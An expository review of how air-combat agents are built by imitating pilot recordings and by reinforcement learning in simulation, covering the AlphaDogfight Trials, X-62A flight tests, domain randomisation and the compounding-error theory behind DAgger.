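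In another recording, the pilot accepted 4 seconds of exposure to gain 12 seconds behind an opponent, when staying away would have scored zero. That choice makes sense only if 12 − 4c ≥ 0, so c ≤ 3. The pilot apparently considers a second of exposure between one and three times as important as a second of advantage. Nobody had to ask pilots for that number, which they might have struggled to give. The engineer had to make a similar judgement to set the 15-second threshold in the hand-written missile-evasion tree.

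The answer in this example is uncertain because every value of c from 1 to 3 fits both recordings, and different values would produce different policies in other fights. More recordings can narrow the range if the pilot is consistent. If the pilot sometimes makes mistakes, there may be no value that fits every recording, and the method has to use the closest fit. The method will also wrongly attribute a decision to fear of missiles if the pilot broke off because of low fuel and fuel isn't on the researcher's list.

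A pilot's goals can carry over to an aircraft that flies differently. Gorton and colleagues note that experts are not always optimal, and that the best policy for an expert may be wrong for an agent with different dynamics or capabilities. An uncrewed jet that turns more tightly than an F-16 could pursue an F-16 pilot's priorities with manoeuvres the F-16 could not fly. But learning goals instead of movements weakens two of the arguments for imitation. Teammates might recognise the jet's priorities but not its manoeuvres, and engineers again need a simulator for trial and error, as well as a hand-designed list of features.

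Adversarial imitation is a related method. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats it and behaviour cloning as the two main approaches when recordings include both states and actions. A second network learns to tell the expert's flights from the policy's, and the policy receives a reward when the second network classifies its flights as the expert's. Engineers don't have to list features, but the policy still needs a great deal of practice in a simulator.

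### "Learning to Fly" and its successors

Flight was an early test of behaviour cloning. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, modified a flight simulator to log people's control actions and used the logs to build an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, making two turns, lining up with the runway, descending and landing. Each flight produced up to 1,000 control actions, for a total of about 90,000.

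The team trained on each person's data separately because people kept the aircraft level in different ways. One might adjust the throttle, while another made regular small movements of the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose. The team divided the plan into seven stages, and a program built a separate decision tree for each of four controls in each stage, making 28 trees per person. Programmers wrote the code that decided when one stage ended and the next began, so even this early clone was partly hand-written.

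Reaction time caused a subtler difficulty. A person moves the stick in response to an earlier event, so pairing the movement with the state at the same instant teaches the wrong association. The team paired each action with an earlier state but had to guess the delay, because people take at least a second to respond to a sudden event but may prepare in advance for a turn they see coming. Bain and Sammut admit that there is no way to know which event prompted an action, so researchers have to infer it from the recordings.

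One of the take-off trees was short enough to read:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, hold it there.
- Otherwise, if the aircraft is moving, pull back firmly.

The autopilot applied its commands after the same delay, so the nose usually reached about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved. The pilot had been easing off early to allow for the delay, and the tree learned that habit without anyone describing it.

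The autopilots flew the whole plan very smoothly. Human logs contain slips and corrections, and the program removed many of these by cutting back branches with little support in the data. Researchers called this the clean-up effect. Michie and Camacho reported it on a simulated F-16, where an autopilot built from 72 learned behaviours controlled the aircraft more tightly than the person it had learned from.

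According to Bain and Sammut, the same clones could fail entirely in situations outside their training data, and their rules were often long and hard to understand. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) found both faults in the F-16 work as well as in the 1992 experiment. Bain and Sammut traced the failures to the lack of goals. A clone might learn "in this situation, push the stick left", but its rules didn't include the purpose of the push, so it couldn't find another way to achieve that purpose. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut responded by having their clones learn the pilot's goals separately from the skill of reaching them. These clones could reuse what they had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. None of these early autopilots had to deal with an opponent.

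### Clones of single manoeuvres

Most of the recent experiments also cover non-combat manoeuvres. They replace the decision trees with neural networks, often long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward from earlier moments. All of them took place in simulators.

The first constraint is data, because realistic pilot models depend on large sets of recordings, which are often unavailable or expensive to produce. *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning in a Fighter Pilot Behavior Modelling Context*, Sandström's master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, addresses this problem with transfer learning, in which a network first trains on a related problem with plenty of data and then adjusts to the real one with much less. Sandström, Luotsinen and Oskarsson developed the idea in *Fighter pilot behavior cloning* (2022). In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology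 for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) credit them with showing that a cloned policy could move between flight simulators with different dynamics while still flying like a human. Their choice of inputs reduced the amount of data the network needed and helped it adapt faster. The task involved only manoeuvring, with no enemy or weapons.

*Autonomous Pop-Up Attack Maneuver Using Imitation Learning* (Dantas, 2024) used 30 simulator recordings of one Brazilian Air Force fighter pilot. In a pop-up attack, the aircraft climbs rapidly to engage a target and then descends quickly to avoid return fire. An LSTM network learned to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle inputs from the aircraft's position, attitude, motion and distance to the target.

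Dantas reports an average R² of 0.72 when testing on recordings held back from training. The measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where â is the prediction and ā is the pilot's average input. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. At 0.72, the typical error is √0.28 ≈ 0.53 times the normal spread of the pilot's inputs. That is a real resemblance, though a loose one for a manoeuvre flown close to the ground. The inputs also included latitude and longitude, so the network may partly have learned where in the simulated landscape this pilot tended to pull up. Dantas judged the model by how closely its predictions matched the recordings. After the *Aero-VPA* result, that can't count as evidence that the clone could complete an attack, and nothing in the test shot back.

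Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, did test their clones in flight. They recruited 25 amateurs, from complete beginners to flight-simulator enthusiasts, to fly an aerobatic propeller aircraft in Microsoft Flight Simulator X. The volunteers produced 162 examples of the Immelmann (a half loop upwards followed by a half roll), 153 of the Split-S (a half roll followed by a half loop downwards) and 157 of the Half Cuban Eight, a longer manoeuvre related to the Immelmann.

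The team scored every example on geometry. An Immelmann, for instance, should reverse the aircraft's heading by 180 degrees, so a turn of 170 degrees had an error of 10. They then trained one clone on all the examples and others on the best 90, 75 and 60 per cent, and had each clone fly its manoeuvre five times.

Discarding the worst flying from the training data helped, up to a point. For the Immelmann, the clone trained on the best 75 per cent of examples was the most consistent, and the one trained on the best 60 per cent was worse, perhaps because it had too few examples. For the Split-S, the best clone was trained on 90 per cent, and four of its five runs would have ranked in the top quarter of the human examples. For the Half Cuban Eight, the 60 per cent clone scored best but would start the manoeuvre only at close to 200 knots. Since 140 knots was enough to complete the loop and the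 aircraft could reach only 240, the team preferred the 75 per cent clone.

A clone can fly better than the people it learned from because training tends to average out their errors. If 25 people each add an independent random error of typical size σ to the right action, the error of their average is about σ/√25, a fifth as large. Averaging does not remove an error that most of them share. For example, many of the volunteers began the Split-S loop before they had finished rolling upside down. When Freitas and colleagues later chained the clones into an aerobatic display, the Split-S showed signs of drifting during that same roll.

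Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that five runs per clone are too few for firm statistics. The teachers were also amateurs, which set a low standard. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection to an earlier clone trained on 30 Immelmann turns, arguing that data from non-expert pilots is not realistic enough for real use. Outflying amateur teachers is good evidence that averaging works. It is less clear whether a clone could outfly fighter pilots in the same way, because their remaining errors are smaller and more likely to be habits they all learned in training.

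### From an F-16 model to a Turkish jet

Sever and colleagues had only a small amount of expert data. Turkish Aerospace Industries supplied recordings of a pilot flying the Split-S and the chandelle, a steep climbing turn, in one of the company's own aircraft. The company wanted a model that could stand in for scarce test pilots when engineers try out design changes.

To generate more training data, the researchers took the pilot's rates of roll, pitch and yaw and had a conventional controller reproduce them on an open-source model of the F-16, starting from a range of speeds and heights. The 56 simulations produced 705 samples each, or 39,480 in all. An LSTM network then learned to predict the control inputs from the previous 50 samples. The network therefore learned from the controller's inputs rather than the pilot's, although the shape of the manoeuvre came from the pilot.

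Plain behaviour cloning reproduced the Split-S poorly. The mean squared error in the rotation rates was 0.154, or a typical error of √0.154 ≈ 0.39 radians (22 degrees) per second. Two further rounds of training, in which the controller supplied corrections while the clone flew, cut this to about 6 degrees per second. On the gentler chandelle, the error fell from 7 degrees per second to 4.

To adapt the policy to the Turkish aircraft, the team froze most of the network, assuming that those parts encoded how aircraft move in general. They retrained about 104,000 of the network's 1.08 million adjustable numbers on a single demonstration of 669 samples. The transferred policy flew both manoeuvres, with a typical error of 4 degrees a second in the Split-S and just under 9 in the chandelle.

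Sever and colleagues overstate this result when they call it exceptional generalisation. They tested the policy at 750 feet a second and 15,000 feet, the speed and altitude of the one demonstration it had learned from. When they made the aircraft heavier, the policy began each manoeuvre smoothly but failed to complete it. They fixed this by adding a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, to correct the policy's outputs. The experiment is good evidence that a little pilot data can be enough to reproduce manoeuvres on a similar aircraft under similar conditions. It had no opponent, so engineers can't learn from it when a pilot would choose a Split-S in a fight.

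### Evolving readable behaviour from demonstrations

Cloned behaviour can be represented in forms other than a neural network. FFI's *Imitation learning for modelling air combat behaviour* (2023) describes an attempt to produce behaviour transition networks, the kind of diagram that developers draw by hand in Stottler Henke's software. An instructor could read and edit such a diagram.

The parts of a diagram are either present or absent, so the small numerical adjustments used to train neural networks don't suit diagrams well. FFI used an evolutionary algorithm instead. It created a population of candidate diagrams, had each one control a simulated aircraft, and scored them on how closely their flying matched a demonstration rather than on whether they won. It then combined and altered the better ones to make the next generation.

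The evolved diagrams imitated simple demonstrations in three simple scenarios. Gorton and colleagues list the tasks as patrolling and fleeing in two dimensions, with the agent controlling only its manoeuvres. The agent may be fleeing from another aircraft, but imitating an escape falls far short of winning a fight.

Even these tasks took up to 44 hours of computing, equivalent to 92 days of simulated flight. The researchers mainly blamed the simulator, a military training program called the Next Generation Threat System. It couldn't run fast and remain reliable because it didn't attach simulation times to the aircraft's states. Without exact times for an aircraft's positions, a simulated flight can't be compared properly with a recording. FFI concluded that future work needs a lightweight simulator designed for machine learning. The long computing time was therefore due more to the use of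 a training simulator than to imitation itself. Behaviour cloning would avoid much of that computing time, since it needs no simulated flights until the policy is ready for testing.

### Recordings with an opponent

To learn tactics from people, a policy needs recordings of people fighting each other. Xue and colleagues began collecting them in simulated cockpits, where pilots used a virtual-reality headset or head tracking to look around for the enemy. Human pilots flew both aircraft in one-on-one dogfights. The aircraft started 10 kilometres apart, either head to head, side by side, or with one chasing the other. The database holds the more experienced pilot's control inputs and flight data, along with the opponent's position and orientation.

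In these recordings, each pilot responds to another person's actions, which recordings of a lone Split-S can't show. But the collectors encouraged pilots to use the standard moves from training, and Burgin and Sidor found that pilots rarely complete such moves in a real dogfight. A policy cloned from these recordings might therefore follow textbook moves more closely than pilots do in combat. Xue and colleagues analysed the data but did not train a policy on it, so the database is a starting point for testing cloned tactics. They noted that few databases of this kind had been published.

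Pilot recordings are just as scarce in the United States. Search tried behaviour cloning in his own simulator with an autopilot and a simple controller as the "experts", although he wrote that the expert would typically be a human. He proposed creating a supply of unclassified recordings from crewed F-16 flights. These recordings would include features of real flight that simulator sessions lack, such as imperfect sensors. However, they would need labels and careful declassification, and would still leave out situations that pilots never met in training.

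Chinese state media have described a simulated opponent that seems to collect its recordings of pilots during everyday use. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* (2021) relays a Global Times report that cited PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. According to that report, Chinese air force pilots had trained against the program for years, and it learned from data it gathered on them in each session. A pilot named Fang Guoyu reportedly beat it by a small margin with carefully planned tactics, but it used the same tactics to defeat him in the next session.

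If the story is accurate, it describes imitation in a fight against a person, which none of the published cloning experiments above tested. But it comes entirely from state-controlled outlets, and The War Zone cautioned that it was unclear how widely the air force used the technology. The account gives no win rate and doesn't identify the learning method. It fits both a program that copied Fang's moves from a log and one that used the log to choose sparring partners for reinforcement learning. One rematch isn't enough to tell which it was, or to rule out that Fang flew worse the second time.

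## The case for learning by trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning can start with almost no knowledge of air combat, whereas hand-written rules and recordings of pilots both start from what people already know. At first the policy moves the controls more or less at random, until rewards begin to shape its behaviour. It can practise for far longer than any pilot and may find tactics that no pilot would have suggested. It also practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which recordings of competent pilots rarely contain.

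The purest version of trial-and-error learning gives the policy no tactical advice. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built an agent of this kind as an opponent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that expert advice in the reward limits what a policy can discover, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second, used a lot of such advice. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe that entry in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, in enough detail to show how the method works and where people still shape the result.

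### Turning a dogfight into a score

At every step the simulator gives the policy a reward, r. Training aims for the highest return, G, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number just below 1. Lockheed's team used soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given situation. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions with high estimated returns. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the policy trying alternatives instead of settling on the first thing that works.

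The contest's own score was too rare to learn from. An aircraft did damage only while its opponent was within about one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d)/2500,

so a shot from 500 feet did damage five times as fast as one from 2,500 feet. An untrained policy might never point the aircraft accurately enough to score at all. Engineers get round this with reward shaping, which adds smaller and more frequent rewards for progress. With advice from fighter pilots, Lockheed's team gave points for getting behind the opponent, pointing at it and closing in. The team took points away for letting the opponent do the same and for flying too low.

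One of Lockheed's policies earned 3 points a step for a well-aimed shot from behind at 1,900 feet. Its penalty for low flying at a height of h feet was

−4 × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))].

At 2,000 feet the penalty is almost zero, and the shot is worth a net 3 points. At 1,300 feet the penalty is 2, and the shot is worth 1. At 1,200 feet the penalty is nearly 4, so taking the shot loses the policy about a point. The policy therefore learns to break off a chase well above the contest's 1,000-foot floor.

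A behaviour tree with the ground check at the top puts avoiding the ground before everything else, whereas a reward function only penalises flying low, and enough points for something else can outweigh the penalty. Another of Lockheed's policies had the same height penalty but earned 5 points for a shot, so firing at 1,200 feet still gained more points than it lost. In 300 evaluation fights, however, the version that Lockheed entered never lost by flying below the minimum altitude.

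Choosing these numbers takes work, as does choosing thresholds for hand-written rules. In his Tunnel simulator, Search began by penalising distance from the centre of the corridor. He then switched to rewards for passing a series of targets, and finally made each target worth more than the one before. The trained policies still didn't reach the end reliably. This was one person's week-long trial, so it is poor evidence of what a funded team could achieve, but it shows that replacing rules with a reward doesn't remove the need for design.

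### Three policies and a selector

Lockheed's agent used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task between policies at different levels. Three low-level policies could each move the controls 50 times a second:

- The control-zone policy tried to hold a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not dislodge it.
- The aggressive shooter favoured close, damaging shots and accepted more risk.
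- The conservative shooter valued all firing positions about equally and worked harder to evade distant shots.

The team trained each of three policies on its own reward for up to a month and then froze it. A fourth policy, the selector, trained for up to a week to choose among them ten times a second. The selector did at least as well as the best single policy against every opponent, and often much better.

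One reason a selector helps may be the discount factor, γ, which the team set to 0.99 at both levels. At 50 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent, of an immediate one. At the selector's ten steps a second, it counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Training therefore gives the selector a much stronger incentive to give up a poor shot now for a better position later.

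Lockheed's tests are also relevant to APL's argument against expert advice. One version, in which the selector's reward depended only on shots by either side, won 91 more fights than it lost, out of 300. Two later versions kept the same low-level policies but restored the rewards for aim and height, and they won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The starting positions in training also changed, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that expert advice helped the policy more than it limited it, at least with the weeks of computing that Lockheed had.

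### Practising against earlier versions

In self-play, a policy trains by fighting copies of itself. This avoids training it only against weak opponents, from which it soon has nothing left to learn, or only against strong ones, to which it may lose every time without learning what works. APL's system keeps a library of frozen earlier versions of the policy, and the newest version fights them, facing the more skilled ones more often. Once its win rate reaches a target, the system adds a copy of it to the library and training continues. The older versions stay in the library so that the policy doesn't learn to beat only one rival.

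Lockheed first trained its agent against easy scripted opponents. When the agent was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of it and imitations of other teams' entries. The agent trained against 30 opponents in addition to its current self, and spent more time on the ones it had trouble beating.

Heron Systems, the small company that won the contest, trained its agent, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. These agents had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat every type of opponent in the contest, including a human.

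### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams had less than a year to prepare. In each fight, two simulated F-16s fought with guns only for up to 300 seconds, and an aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost. In the early trials the teams faced APL's agents, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to the one that had learned by self-play. The final took place over three days in August 2020. All eight teams fought APL's agents and then each other, and the best four went into a knockout.

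Aviation Today (2020) gives the finishing order. The teams' methods are harder to establish because the organisers' account doesn't describe them separately. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021) explain what Boeing's subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences did in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2020) describes its own entry.

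| Place | Team | Known method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heron Systems | Reinforcement learning against a league of agents |
| 2 | Lockheed Martin | Hierarchical reinforcement learning with rewards based on pilots' advice |
| 3 | Aurora Flight Sciences | Reinforcement learning, imitation learning and hand-written logic |
| 4 | PhysicsAI | Not described by the organisers |
| 5 | SoarTech | Not described by the organisers |
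| 6 | GTRI | Pilot interviews turned into equations, plus training by reward |
| 7 | EpiSci | Not described by the organisers |
| 8 | Perspecta Labs | Not described by the organisers |

Aurora's entry used all three ways of making a policy. Its engineers wrote a targeting controller and an expert system with state machines and objectives designed by pilots. They also trained an agent, first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning against the hand-written agents. SoarTech, which had brought the rule-based TacAir-Soar into military use, finished fifth, but that result is evidence about written rules only if its entry was similar to TacAir-Soar.

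Heron beat Aurora 17–2 in its semi-final and Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Bell said many of the fights with Lockheed were decided in fractions of a second, when the aircraft were nose to nose and only Falco's aim stayed within the one-degree cone. He attributed this to smoother control, since Falco changed its commands only about ten times a second. Pope and colleagues give another explanation. Their agent made 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, where each did less damage. Within 800 feet it tended to break off and look for a better position, while Falco kept firing.

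Pope and colleagues suspect that the way they trained their agent contributed to its losses to Falco. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooting policies more practice, which made fights so long that a good position mattered more than a quick burst of damage. They had also left the opponent's health out of both the policy's inputs and its reward, so the policy couldn't detect when one more shot would win. Most of the lost fights ended with Falco close to destruction. Lockheed's agent had learned to pursue a reward that differed slightly from winning the contest. The team could only infer a likely cause from the way the agent flew, whereas Burgin's engineers could trace the fault to particular rules when their rule-based program stalled.

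Falco then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. It won all five fights, and Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2020). In the last fight, Banger took Falco down near the floor, where Heron's earlier agents had crashed in almost half of their defensive situations. He survived longer but still lost. Lockheed's lesser-known agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

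### What the simulator gave the machine

Falco usually flew straight at its opponent, fired, and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force training rules don't allow pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take such head-on shots. Banger said those rules had become habits that Falco could exploit. A real enemy wouldn't follow the rules either, so this advantage might survive outside the simulator. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him in combat. But a jet that destroys its opponent at such close range may fly into the wreckage and be lost too.

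The simulated weapon was easier to aim than a real gun. It fired no shells and instantly damaged targets within a cone in front of the aircraft. Falco therefore never had to predict where its target would be when shells arrived, the problem that may have caused Death Claw, the automatic gun run, to fail.

Falco also had the exact position, speed and orientation of its opponent at all times. At 3,000 feet, one degree spans only about 52 feet, so a modest error in the opponent's position would have made many of Falco's shots miss. Some conditions favoured Banger, who felt no g-forces and could adapt between fights, while the rules didn't let Falco learn during the event. But he saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset, and GTRI notes that fighter pilots don't usually train that way.

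Dan Javorsek, the DARPA manager who ran the contest, warned that "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." In remarks reported by The Next Web (2020), he suggested that the agents might have gained their advantage from a software quirk that nobody had considered. The 5–0 result is good evidence that trial and error can produce very accurate, aggressive flying when the policy has complete information about its opponent, but weak evidence that Falco would win a gunfight between real aircraft.

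### Into the air with the X-62A

Running Lockheed's agent on a different type of graphics processor changed its network's outputs by about one part in a million, which is much less than the difference between a real aircraft and its simulation. Repeated 50 times a second, these small changes sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team retrained the policies on rounded numbers to make their behaviour consistent.

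Combat agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. Over 12 flights, agents from the Air Combat Evolution programme dogfought simulated opponents, while agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought at longer range. Air Combat Evolution's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Engineers could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

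Search credits reinforcement learning for the dogfighting programme's general progress, but that doesn't establish how each team trained its agent. Shield AI had bought Heron in 2021, yet The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) notes that DARPA did not list Falco among the agents that flew. A team from MIT and the Air Force prepared a "liquid time-constant" network for flight in six months, but that name describes the network's design, and engineers can also train such a network by imitation. In the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official from the laboratory's programme said only that its agents had trained with modelling, simulation and high-performance computing.

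In 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights. Kohler says the agents used machine learning, but doesn't name the method or give a score. The encounters are strong evidence that a learned policy can manoeuvre a real fighter near another one. They were not a test of Falco's winning tactic, which depended on coming within about 100 feet of the opponent.

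### Have Remy and domain randomisation

Pope and colleagues had listed domain randomisation among their next steps towards real aircraft. It means varying the simulator's physics and scenarios during training so that reality falls somewhere within the range practised. If ξ stands for one set of simulator settings, training looks for the policy with the best average return over many sets:

J(π) = E[G(π, ξ)].

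Suppose an F-16 takes one second to roll into a turn in the simulator but 1.3 seconds in reality. A policy that always practises with the simulator's roll time may learn to begin its turn at the last safe moment, which would be too late in the real jet. If each practice flight uses a different roll time between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds, waiting that long often fails, so the policy learns to turn earlier. Turning earlier loses a little performance in an aircraft that rolls quickly, and the variation doesn't help if the real roll time is far outside the range.

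Lockheed and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School used this method in 2025, in a missile-evasion project called Have Remy. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed built dozens of agents, trained them in simple, randomised simulations, and moved the best ones to more accurate simulators. At least five then flew the X-62A on about six live flights that autumn. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. A simulated missile approached, and the crew took back control when the agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

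Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions before flight and more than 100 test points in the air. That many simulated missions strongly suggests reinforcement learning, but the article does not mention it, and an evolutionary algorithm would also need many. Lockheed could recreate an agent's in-flight behaviour in its simulator, which let engineers correct the agent in hours.

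The head of Lockheed's Skunk Works told Defense One (2026) that the aircraft had responded "in a tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive". The participants described the result more narrowly. They said they were testing whether skills learned in simulation carried over to a real jet, and all of them agreed that the skills did. They were not testing whether the agents avoided every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. Have Remy is therefore useful evidence about transferring flying skill, but without a published escape rate it is little evidence about survival.

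### A left turn that began with a roll to the right

The pilots recognised most of the agents' manoeuvres, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. But one agent turned left in a way they didn't expect. It rolled right and pushed the nose away from the canopy. The crew floated in their seats through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

The physics is sound. If φ is the bank angle, positive to the right, and n is the load in g, positive when the pilot pulls, the aircraft's sideways acceleration is

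a = ng sin φ.

In a left turn, a must be negative. Pilots turn left by banking left and pulling back on the stick. Banking right and pushing also works, but the turn is slower because an F-16 can pull about 9 g and push only about 3. In a steep bank at 200 metres a second, pulling turns the aircraft at roughly 25 degrees a second and pushing at roughly 8.

The manoeuvre could still have been a discovery. Pilots avoid pushing the stick hard forward partly because negative g is unpleasant and can injure them, which wouldn't matter in an uncrewed jet. Pushing also brings the nose down, and diving is a common way to evade a missile. The agent may have found a quick way into a dive that pilots avoided out of habit. The real aircraft also flew the manoeuvre, so it didn't rely on physics that existed only in the simulator.

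A gap in the reward is an equally simple explanation. If the reward counted only escape, it would not have penalized the crew's discomfort. In scenarios where every turn led to escape, or none did, a weak turn would have scored as well as a strong one, so training would not have discouraged it. Engineers could test this by flying the same encounter in simulation with both kinds of turn, against several models of the missile, and comparing how far the missile misses. Neither published account of the flights reports such a test. Falco's head-on attack at least had a long record of wins under the contest's rules. Engineers should treat the pushed turn as a fault in the training until it has comparable evidence behind it, and in a jet with people on board it is a fault even with that evidence.

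### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

In an April 2026 test called HAVE HEAT, an agent on the X-62A received live data from Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that was tracking a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts in eight flights.

The test only partly weakens the objection that learned policies work only with perfect information. The pod turned its infrared readings into targeting information before the agent used them, and an intercept means reaching a useful position, not defeating an aircraft that fights back. Lockheed doesn't state how many attempts failed. It made the agents with Supermassive, the simulation system behind Have Remy, but again doesn't name the training method. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force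 expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) don't name it either.

The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an ordinary F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The F-16 belongs to VENOM, whose engineers had automated its flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA did not explain how the agent had learned to fly, so the flights are evidence that the equipment works, but not yet evidence for any training method.

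VENOM's jets will test agents for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which concerns several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range. This will be harder to learn by trial and error than dogfighting, because rewards arrive later. With the discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second used in Lockheed's selector, a missile hit 30 seconds after launch counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of an immediate reward. Engineers can make decisions less frequent, raise the discount factor or add rewards for intermediate progress. Adding those rewards would again require someone to decide in advance what counts as good progress.

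## Why a copied pilot can drift away from the recordings

Suppose a cloned policy flying a Split-S begins to pull just before it has finished rolling upside down. The pilot in the recordings always finished the roll first, so the training data contain no example of an aircraft pulling with one wing ten degrees low. The network still outputs a command, based on the most similar situations in its training data. That command is likely to be worse than the last one, and it takes the aircraft into a situation even less like the recordings.

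Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Compounding error is the resulting growth of small imitation mistakes. It is the main theoretical objection to behaviour cloning, and it would arise even if the enemy and the equipment did nothing new, because the policy's own mistakes lead the aircraft into unfamiliar situations.

### Growth with the square of the time

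Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm this can do. Divide a flight into T steps, each costing between 0 (no harm) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average rate at which the clone's action differs from the pilot's, measured in situations the pilot reached. A short version of the argument has three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the clone is exactly where the pilot would have been, so ε describes it correctly.
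2. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the flight is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. The recordings may say nothing about what follows a mistake, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 on every remaining step. That is at most T.

The extra cost is therefore at most

Tε × T = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 10, equivalent to ten ruined steps out of 100. If the clone returned to the pilot's path after each mistake, so that each mistake spoiled only one step, the figure at the same error rate would be Tε = 0.1, a hundredth of that limit.

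The average loss reaches 10 steps only if the clone has a 10 per cent chance of a mistake on the first step and none later. If the risk is the same on every step, a clone that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps on average. That is about half as many, but for small error rates the loss still roughly quadruples when the flight doubles in length.

A hundred steps is only ten seconds for a policy that decides ten times a second. A fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials could last 300 seconds, or 3,000 steps, which would make T²ε 9,000. That is more than the number of steps in the fight, so the formula guarantees nothing. The limit would fall back to 10 only if the clone made no more than about one mistake in 900,000 decisions.

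Many clones do much better than the limit. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, found that plain cloning gave excellent results on the usual benchmarks, which they considered too simple to show the harder kinds of compounding error. The *Learning to Fly* autopilots also completed their whole flight plan. Much depends on whether the clone has time to correct a mistake, as it does when it wanders slightly off a patrol route but not when it turns the wrong way in front of a missile.

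### Asking the pilot to correct the learner

An obvious remedy is to collect the pilot's advice in the places where the clone goes wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert flies, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
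2. The policy flies, and the software logs the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels those states with the actions they would have taken.
4. Engineers add the labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

In the Split-S example, the pilot would label the bad moment "keep rolling and ease the stick", and the next policy would have an example of how to recover. The expert can also share control with the policy in the early rounds, because a poor policy may mostly reach states that a better one never would.

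DAgger's guarantee depends on how much loss one mistake can cause. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra loss is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner reaches. In the example with 100 steps, a mistake that takes one step to repair gives an extra loss of 0.1, and one that takes 20 steps gives 2. If even the pilot couldn't recover, u is close to T and the extra loss is about 10 again.

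The theory also requires more training rounds for longer flights. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee assumes a policy can achieve low error in the states it visits, and doesn't ensure good performance from limited data. Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In one of the games, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, which can answer any number of queries without tiring.

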